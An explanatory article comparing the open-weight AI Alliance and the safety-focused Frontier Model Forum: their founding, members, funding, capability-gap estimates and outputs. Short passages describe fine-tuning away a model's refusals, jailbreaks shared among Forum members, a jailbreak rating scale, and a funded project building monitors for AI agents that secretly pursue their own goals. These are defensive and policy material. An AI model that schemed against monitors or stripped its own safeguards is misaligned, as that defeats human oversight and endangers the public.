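# The AI Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum and the industry split over open-weight AI

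## What is the difference between open-weight and closed AI, and why do companies form coalitions over it?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies mostly sell access to their strongest models and keep them on servers that they or their partners control. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote AI models that anyone can download. The two coalitions are nominally on opposite sides of a dispute over whether developers should publish a model's weights.

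### What weights are, and what a download allows

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers. During training, a computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. The final numbers are called weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines them as the learned values that, combined with a model's architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation), turn an input into an output. One model that Alibaba released in July 2025 has 235 billion weights, according to the research group Epoch AI. At two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes and fit on one hard drive, so a model that was expensive to train can be copied for almost nothing.

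Customers of a closed model send their text to computers that the developer or a partner runs, and never receive the weights. The company running the model can log the traffic, refuse requests, raise the price, or alter or retire the model. With an open-weight model, users can download the weights and run the model without that company.

One attraction of open-weight models is privacy, since the data never has to leave the user's own machines. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy among the reasons for the growth of open models in 2026, along with lower cost and the ability to audit and modify a model. Hardware limits which models people can run themselves. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of a widely used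 capability index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. People without a server can rent one or pay any hosting company that offers the same model. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold in August 2026, for example, its customers could in principle run the same weights elsewhere.

Having the weights also lets researchers look inside the model while it runs, and lets anyone fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of chosen examples, which can add a skill, a language or a tone. Developers have built more than 170,000 derived models on Alibaba's Qwen series alone, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

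Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. These refusals depend on the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train them away, and no filter on a company's server will block the requests. The developer can't recall the model either. It can delete the original download, but existing copies will keep working for as long as someone has a machine to run them on. How much harm results is the most contested question in the dispute.

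Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights, so customers of a closed service can distill its model if they collect enough of its output. Keeping weights secret therefore does not fully keep a model's abilities from competitors.

### Degrees of openness

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, describes openness as a spectrum from closed to open. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall partway along it because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data. Epoch AI sorts models by what outsiders can access. Some models are never released, such as a mathematics system that Google DeepMind described in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is available only as a service. The Chinese company Moonshot offers the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking for download, with restrictions on use. The weights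 of DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can be downloaded and used without restrictions.

Marcus points out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that users can run a model with unrestricted weights and train it further, but cannot customise or investigate it nearly as much as they could a truly open-source model. The Open Source Initiative notes that without the training code and intermediate versions of the model, an auditor cannot repeat the process that produced the weights, and so has trouble finding out when and where a bias was introduced.

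OSI tried to fix the meaning of the stricter term in October 2024, when it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The Open Source Initiative holds that these freedoms are empty without the materials an engineer would need to change the system, so the developer must release:

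- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item, the hardest, requires a full description of the training data, including its origin, selection and labelling, and a list of where to get whatever is public or for sale. The developer does not have to hand over every document. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared. A hospital could still use the description to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Critics wanted access to all the data, arguing that nobody can otherwise reproduce or check a system. OSI answered that this would limit open-source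 AI to a tiny niche of models that can be trained on open data alone.

Few well-known models meet even the compromise. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Most of these come from research groups, though T5 is Google's. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Grok from Elon Musk's X failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. OSI stressed that the exercise was meant to test the definition and did not certify any model.

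In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires. That requirement comes from OSI's 2024 definition of open-source AI, but the ten criteria printed beside the finding come from its older definition for ordinary software, which has no rule about training data. Mozilla chose prominent models, and its introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. So a developer can meet the standard, but the developers of the models that most people use have not. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first edition carry an OSI-approved licence, but OSI warns that this does not make them open-source AI.

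The missing material matters more because use is so concentrated. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, so a few developers' undisclosed choices about data affect a great many products. People still use the terms loosely. Mozilla's survey has "open source" in its title but uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise.

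### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly two to five months behind the best closed models on broad measures, and six months or more behind on some specific skills.

Mozilla and Epoch AI both track the gap between open-weight and closed models. Hugging Face published an estimate on 30 November 2026 in Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, and 凤凰网 reported the figures the next day. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026) calculated the newest estimate on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

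| Source | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests; average since January | 4 months (8 points) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score | 3 points |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete, from data by the evaluator METR | about 4.4 months |
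| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Hugging Face, via 凤凰网 | November 2026 | A combined leaderboard by the research group AI World | 2–5 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, built for comparison over time | 93 days |

Raschka's method is the easiest to follow. He counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by one each day afterward. Any such figure therefore depends on how recently models were released. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177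 days behind, about three months more than Kimi, its Chinese rival.

The gap between open and closed models is not clearly closing. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Open models would catch up if these rates continued, but the estimate relies on a simplified reconstruction of METR's method, and the directly measured lags do not yet show the gap narrowing.

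The averages also hide wide differences between tests. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, and 凤凰网 reports that most of the open models tested scored under 10%. Mozilla also found that Kimi K3 came first in a blind vote on website code but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo rating points on professional knowledge work, which corresponds to Fable 5 winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Mozilla cautions that vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

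The headline figures probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so a secret test better shows how the model handles new problems. Interconnects, a newsletter generally friendly to open models, also reports that they perform less well in long working sessions than their scores suggest. All the comparisons also leave out anything the closed labs have built but not released, as Raschka notes of his own.

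Some of the organisations that made these measurements have an interest in the results. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, Hugging Face hosts open models, and AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) discloses that Nvidia supports the group's research programme, though without editorial control. These interests probably have not distorted the broad result much, since Epoch AI's general figure falls within Hugging Face's range.

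### Why companies form coalitions over it

A much cheaper rival is a commercial threat to a company that makes its money by selling access to a closed model, even if the rival is a few months behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while Claude Fable 5 costs $50. The price gap per finished task is smaller but still large. On DeepSWE, the newer GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, according to 凤凰网.

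Giving weights away brings in little money directly. Open models account for 20% of usage by volume and 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative. A company that releases weights therefore tends to sell something else, such as chips, cloud computing or consulting, and cheap, capable models raise demand for it. Both open-weight and closed businesses depend on what governments allow. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in his introduction to the survey that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

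A coalition lets companies do things that are hard for one firm to do alone. Members can pool engineers to build shared tools, such as test suites that each would otherwise have to write itself. They can agree on standards, such as how to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and lawmakers who need a method may adopt the existing one. They can also lobby together and lend each other legitimacy. A chip maker's call for open weights sounds less like a sales pitch when universities and research institutes sign it too.

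In the United States, such a body usually takes one of two legal forms, named after sections of the tax code. A trade association, or 501(c)(6), is a nonprofit that promotes its members' common business interests and is funded mainly by their dues. A charity, or 501(c)(3), must serve charitable, educational or scientific purposes. The AI Alliance has one of each. Organisations pay a fee to join its trade association, and gifts to it are not tax-deductible as charitable contributions. Its charity charges no fee but expects members to contribute resources, and gifts to it are typically deductible. A trade association may lobby for its members' interests without a fixed limit, whereas a charity may lobby only as a limited part of its work and may not support candidates for office.

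## Why was the AI Alliance founded in December 2023, and who joined?

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, near the end of a year in which governments had started to ask whether developers should be free to publish model weights. In *The future of AI is too important* (2023), an essay for launch day, IBM's research director Darío Gil wrote that the organisers had spent six months gathering members. They must therefore have started around June, before the White House commitments of July and the executive order and Bletchley summit that autumn. Those events did not prompt the effort, but they gave the members more reason to want a joint voice in politics.

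### Llama and the White House commitments

Meta released its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights, and in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) Meta recommended the series to researchers without large computing budgets. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the licence barred commercial use and that Meta decided case by case who could have the model. In early March someone put the model online for anyone to download. According to Vaughan-Nichols's *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (2023), Meta sent takedown orders to the code-sharing site GitHub and to Hugging Face, then gave up and embraced the release. In December 2023 Hugging Face joined Meta as a founding member of the Alliance.

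Meta deliberately published Llama 2 on 18 July, free for both research and commercial use. Meta (2023) named Microsoft as its preferred partner, and Microsoft (2023) praised Meta's "open approach" and offered the model to its cloud customers. Converge Digest's *Meta releases Llama 2 LLM* lists Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and IBM among the other supporters. Companies could build products on a capable model without paying OpenAI or Google, so any later restriction on weights would affect businesses as well as researchers.

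Three days later, on 21 July, President Biden brought seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to the White House to announce voluntary safety commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agreed that developers should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". In the full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, they also agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it, and watch for insiders who might steal them.

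The commitments didn't stop a company from publishing weights on purpose, and they covered only models more powerful than any already released, so Llama 2 fell outside them. But open developers had to worry about the precedent. The White House and the leading developers had agreed to guard weights like trade secrets, which suits a company that sells access to a closed model better than one that plans to give the weights away. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for a second round in September, contains the same commitment on weights. Signatories also promised to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of the seven first-round signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum later in July, without Meta.

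### The executive order, Bletchley and Mozilla's statement

On 30 October Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term covers large general-purpose models that people could use for seriously dangerous purposes. The order lists both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards (Federal Register, 2023). Officials had to ask about fine-tuning by malicious users, the value of open weights for safety research, and possible "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms".

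The order itself restricted no release. But for the next nine months, officials would be deciding whether to recommend restrictions, and anyone who could supply evidence or organise responses had a chance to influence them. (The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, eventually found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It was looking for evidence of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.)

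Two days after the order, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, attended by about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, where open models came up several times. One group accepted that open models help research and transparency, but noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. A group of scientists wanted to discuss open and closed release, "but not too heatedly". Another group, chaired by Rebecca Finlay, had licensing and open-source models on its agenda. Finlay heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which later became a founding member of the Alliance.

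Some of the ideas raised at the summit would have been hard on open developers. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. A regulator who applied this presumption would have good reason to be strictest with open-weight developers, because they can't recall a model. The summary also records the view that open models promote innovation and transparency. The presumption was only a suggestion, but companies did agree to let governments test their next models before release.

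Some open developers attended the summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta and the French open-weight developer Mistral among the companies at that session, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM is not on the list. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* reported that China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, used the summit to call for AI "available to the public under open-source terms".

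In the same week, supporters of open models replied to the safety arguments with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They conceded that criminals can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. The signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, co-founders of Mistral and Hugging Face, the head of the Open Source Initiative, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. More than 1,500 people signed within about a week, and the total eventually reached 1,821.

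The statement contains no specific policy demand, and its signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), posted on 7 November, explains their fears more clearly. It objects to talk at Bletchley of licensing large language models, and to proposals elsewhere that would shut down open-source AI because of existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity. A licence requirement would favour companies with the money and lawyers to get one. Mozilla was happier with the American order because the Commerce inquiry would look at benefits as well as risks.

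The European Union was closer to binding law. On 6 December, the day after the Alliance's launch, negotiators were due to begin what they hoped would be the final talks on the AI Act. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) noted that negotiators were still debating an exemption for some "free and open-source AI components".

### What the founders announced

In their launch announcement, the members of the AI Alliance planned to start or expand projects with six objectives:

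- build benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools, and promote them to developers;
- advance open foundation models, including multilingual models, scientific models and models that handle more than text;
- encourage a wider choice of AI chips by developing the software that makes them usable;
- support AI training and exploratory academic research;
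- produce educational material for the public and policymakers on the benefits and risks of AI, on solutions, and on "precision regulation";
- start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe open development.

The catalogue is one of the more concrete items. Businesses that run an open-weight model themselves have to find their own filters and monitoring, so a trustworthy list would help, but the founders did not explain who would vet the tools or by what standard.

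The Alliance's aim for chips is partly commercial. Most AI software in 2023 worked first and best on Nvidia's chips, and three of the founding members (AMD, Intel and Cerebras) sold competing ones. Better software for other chips would help these companies win customers and give universities and small firms more hardware to choose from.

"Precision regulation" was IBM's phrase for rules on particular high-risk uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, and the company had used it for several years. Under such rules, a bank that used a model to decide on loans would have legal duties, while the developer who published the model's weights would have few or none. The phrase placed the Alliance on one side of the question that the Commerce Department had just begun to study, though the wording looks neutral.

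The founders also promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee, which would set standards for the projects. Working groups of members would do the work. But Gil told Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that the organisers were still designing the governance and might set up an external nonprofit. *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that members would start projects and run them autonomously, and that others could join as they saw fit.

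The announcement included no budget or deadlines and did not require members to publish any weights of their own. Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, told Lazzaro that the members had "double-digit billion dollars of R&D capacity", but this was their combined research capacity, not money they had pledged to the Alliance.

### Who joined and who was missing

The AI Alliance listed 57 founding partners, including IBM and Meta. The table below groups them by main activity, though several companies would fit in more than one row.

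| Type | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 3 | AMD, Cerebras, Intel |
| Model developers | 9 | Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, ServiceNow, Silo AI, Stability AI, Together AI |
| Software and cloud firms | 11 | Aitomatic, Anyscale, Fenrir, FPT Software, LangChain, LlamaIndex, OpenTeams, Oracle, Quansight, Red Hat, Roadzen |
| Computer and electronics makers | 2 | Dell, Sony |
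| Universities and university institutes | 20 | Berkeley, Cornell, Dartmouth, EPFL, ETH Zurich, Hebrew University, Illinois, IIT Bombay, Imperial College, INSAIT, Keio, Mass Open Cloud Alliance, Mohamed bin Zayed University, New York University, Notre Dame, Rensselaer, Texas at Austin, Tokyo, TU Munich, Yale |
| Public agencies and intergovernmental bodies | 5 | A*STAR (Singapore), CERN, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, NASA, the US National Science Foundation |
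| Other nonprofits | 7 | Cleveland Clinic, Fast.ai, Linux Foundation, MLCommons, NumFOCUS, Partnership on AI, Simons Foundation |

Companies made up 25 of the 57 members. Slightly fewer than 57 were independent, since IBM owns Red Hat and Travis Oliphant ran both OpenTeams and Quansight. Half of the universities were outside the United States. The Alliance was founded five weeks after Wu's appeal at Bletchley, but no Chinese organisation joined, although Chinese companies later built the strongest open-weight models.

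The public and academic members gave the coalition a standing that technology firms alone would have lacked. Some also had practical reasons to join. Biden's executive order had given the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot programme providing academics with computing power, data and tools for AI research. The foundation's director welcomed the Alliance as a partner in that pilot, which would pass the members' tools on to researchers.

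An institution's membership did not mean that everyone there supported open-source AI. Berkeley joined through its computing college, but on launch day O'Brien quoted a Berkeley scholar, David Evan Harris, among the critics. Harris thought open source had worked well for other technology but that AI was different, and he compared its dangers to those in the film *Oppenheimer*.

The best-known AI companies did not join. Andy Thurai, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance* (2023), listed Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as absent, as well as smaller firms such as Databricks and Cohere. His list includes all four founders of the Frontier Model Forum. Gil complained that "a very small number of institutions" had dominated the conversation about AI, and replied "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones.

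Several organisations missing from the list of founding members had supported open models. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all backed Llama 2 less than five months earlier. *Champion for Openness*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Mistral and the developers of GPT Neo were also missing, although both had released models under more permissive licences than Meta's. Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative were not founding members either.

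Dave Vellante, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023), was not very surprised by the leaders' absence, because they already had most of the public's attention. He thought Amazon would have been a natural leader for such a group, since its cloud business offers customers a wide range of models. His colleague Rob Strechay thought companies that stayed out could have a problem if governments came to treat the Alliance as an important partner.

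### What the founders wanted, and what observers doubted

IBM's executives presented the Alliance as a check on concentrated power. Shortly after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days, Gil cited the episode to argue that AI was too important to leave to "a small cast of characters" working in relative secrecy. He saw the industry approaching a choice between control by a few closed companies and development by many institutions.

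Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told O'Brien more bluntly that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach", meaning an attempt to get rules written in a company's own favour. He compared it to the way Microsoft had long opposed open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office. LeCun had similarly accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" that autumn.

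The official announcement was much milder and did not criticise closed developers. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta believed AI was better "when AI is developed openly", but that the members' shared tools and knowledge would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". This makes practical sense, because a good test for dangerous abilities works on both closed and open models. It also left Meta free to keep a future model closed. Google or OpenAI could have joined the alliance Clegg described without changing how they released their models, whereas Padilla had described them as the problem.

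Many observers suspected commercial motives. Thurai told SiliconANGLE that IBM might benefit a lot if other members began using its chips, cloud and software, but doubted that they would gain much. Lazzaro asked whether the alliance could end up helping already dominant companies, and reported that researchers had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". She also saw some balance in the membership, which included CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions.

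Wai Chee Dimock, a humanities scholar at Harvard's Center for the Environment, wanted Meta and IBM to be more open about their own conduct. In Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*, she noted that within a day of the Alliance's launch, Meta had announced an image generator trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos. She suggested that "openness" for Meta could mean exploiting its users' privacy and property. But she thought Llama might prove less dangerous than OpenAI's products because so many people could inspect it.

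Closed developers had commercial motives too. In April 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that there were obvious "near-term and commercial incentives against open source", as O'Brien recounts. His longer-term concern was safety, and he gave the example of a future AI system that could set up its own biological laboratory. Both sides stood to profit from the policy they favoured, so motive alone is a poor guide to which was right about the risks.

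Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta's social media business, raised a more immediate safety objection, telling O'Brien that releasing such models to the public was "completely irresponsible" while there were no guardrails. The Alliance's planned safety tools could help developers who wanted to use a model responsibly, but they could not stop someone who had downloaded the weights from removing the safeguards.

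Thurai argued that developers already had tools for much of what the Alliance planned, such as MLPerf for measuring performance and AI Fairness 360 for detecting bias. But Alliance members had built both tools, which weakens his objection. MLCommons developed MLPerf, and IBM developed AI Fairness 360. A coalition could still be useful by vetting and connecting existing tools. Thurai was right, however, that the founders had so far produced only promises. He told SiliconANGLE that the launch looked like "more of an attention-seeking headline than anything concrete".

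*Champion for Openness* notes that the founders had also not settled what "open" meant. Even Meta's Llama 2 required a special licence for widely used applications. When Lazzaro asked IBM for the Alliance's definition, Raghavan said it did not yet have a point of view. He wanted a working group to define different levels of openness and decide what, if anything, developers must always disclose.

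## How does the AI Alliance differ from the Frontier Model Forum?

The Frontier Model Forum is a group of six companies that build or run frontier models. It works mostly on preventing people from using those models for weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Alliance is a far larger coalition that includes universities, chip makers and software firms, and it encourages more people to build and use open AI. Meta co-founded the Alliance and joined the Forum less than six months later.

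### Who can join the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after making their White House commitments. According to the launch text in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety, and contribute to joint work. The founders defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, taken literally, covers only models that do not exist yet.

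The Forum later loosened its definition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, a general-purpose model now counts if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. A company also no longer has to both develop and deploy such models. Under the rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, it needs the expertise and resources to do one or the other at scale. It must also:

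- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lives, and that a review can delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of AI's effects on society;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

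None of these rules requires members to keep their weights secret, and the capability rule probably wouldn't exclude the best open-weight developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best public closed models by only a few months, so it should beat anything that has been in wide use for a year. Moonshot would still have to meet the safety conditions, and all six members so far are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

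Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum under a board with one representative from each member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the six board members, at least four of whom work in policy or public affairs. No university or civil-society group has a seat. Members' fees fund the organisation, which had operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all the 2025 revenue came from fees, the average member paid about $500,000, a small sum for companies of this size.

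### How Meta came to belong to both

Amazon and Meta became the Frontier Model Forum's first new members on 20 May 2024. The Forum required both to show that they were building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development.

Nick Clegg, who had also spoken for Meta at the Alliance's launch, saw no conflict. He said Meta was committed to a "safer and open AI ecosystem" and that the Forum would let it continue that work with other companies. This was consistent with his statement at the launch, which had also left room for closed models. Meserole welcomed both companies and did not comment on Meta's practice of publishing weights. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, talked about standards and best practices. None of the three mentioned the AI Alliance.

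Llama 2's weights had been public for ten months when the Forum admitted Meta, so the founders evidently did not think that publishing weights was incompatible with a commitment to safety, at least for models of that strength. Meta was joining three companies whose lobbying its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had attacked the previous autumn.

By late 2025 Meta had a clearer formal role in the Forum than in the AI Alliance, which it had co-founded. Polina Zvyagina, its director of AI policy and governance, was on the Forum's board. The leaders named on the AI Alliance website in June 2026 came from IBM, MLCommons, the data company BrightQuery, the web archive Common Crawl and the industrial AI firm Aitomatic, and none came from Meta. When the Forum published a new framework in November 2026, the five other members gave statements of support, but Meta did not. The missing statement is weak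 evidence of a rift, since a company can back a document without providing a quotation, and the Forum's announcements up to July 2026 include no departures.

Like Meta, Partnership on AI and MLCommons link the two groups. The Forum's founders said in July 2023 that they hoped to work with both organisations, which joined the Alliance that December.

### What the Forum produces

Much of the Forum's work concerns "frontier AI frameworks", the written plans that developers use to manage the most severe risks. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how they work. A developer identifies the main risks, such as help with cyberattacks, then sets capability thresholds, the levels of skill that call for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It tests its models against those thresholds, and if a model crosses one and could enable serious harm, the developer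 adds safeguards before deploying it.

By February 2026, every Forum member had published a framework that treated advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum has written five technical reports on implementing these frameworks, covering capability tests, thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments and cyber risks. Each company still writes its own framework, so members can set different thresholds. In a May 2025 brief, the Forum tried to narrow the differences on biological risks by describing what it called an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold.

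The members also exchange information that they do not publish. In March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, all of them signed an agreement that covers three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards;
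- attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum can take part in its information-sharing agreement. Legal protection matters because these companies compete, and competitors who exchange confidential information can break antitrust law. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. It gave no figures for how much they shared or how many problems they fixed as a result, so outsiders can't easily judge the agreement's value. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and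 Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) called for clearer legal protections and described how a developer might voluntarily warn a government agency about a new capability.

The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with about $12 million, to pay for research outside the companies. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second gave more than $5 million to 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second group, which includes Apollo Research and Morgan State University. Apollo is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme, that is, secretly pursue their own goals. Morgan State is comparing how people perform at cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund until the institute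 announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over.

One of the fund's best-known products is the Virology Capabilities Test by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, test whether a model can help someone fix practical problems in virus research. Ordinary biology exams mostly test knowledge that people can look up. Help with troubleshooting is more worrying because it could replace some of the hands-on experience that an inexperienced attacker lacks. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all run the test on both open-weight and closed models.

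In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyber capabilities. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily someone could discover it. They combine the scores into a rating so that developers can fix the worst problems first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened the scale to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

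Three of the Frontier Model Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently want a body with a stronger role. They are planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which cited people familiar with the plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They hope to launch the body by early 2027, and how it would enforce its standards is still unclear.

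### The two bodies side by side

| | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and meet the safety conditions | Companies, universities, public bodies and nonprofits that support open AI |
| Size | 4 founders, 6 members since May 2024 | 57 founding partners |
| Who pays | Member companies, through fees; philanthropists also gave to the AI Safety Fund | Members, through fees to the trade association and resources contributed to the charity |
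| Legal form | A trade association, 501(c)(6) | A charity, 501(c)(3), and a separate trade association |
| What "safety" means | Managing large risks to public safety, especially from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | Making AI systems, especially agents, safe and trustworthy to use and deploy |
| Typical outputs | Technical reports, issue briefs, research grants, confidential exchanges | Open models, data, agents, safety tools and teaching material |
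| Does it lobby? | It says that it does not | Advocacy is one of its three stated activities |

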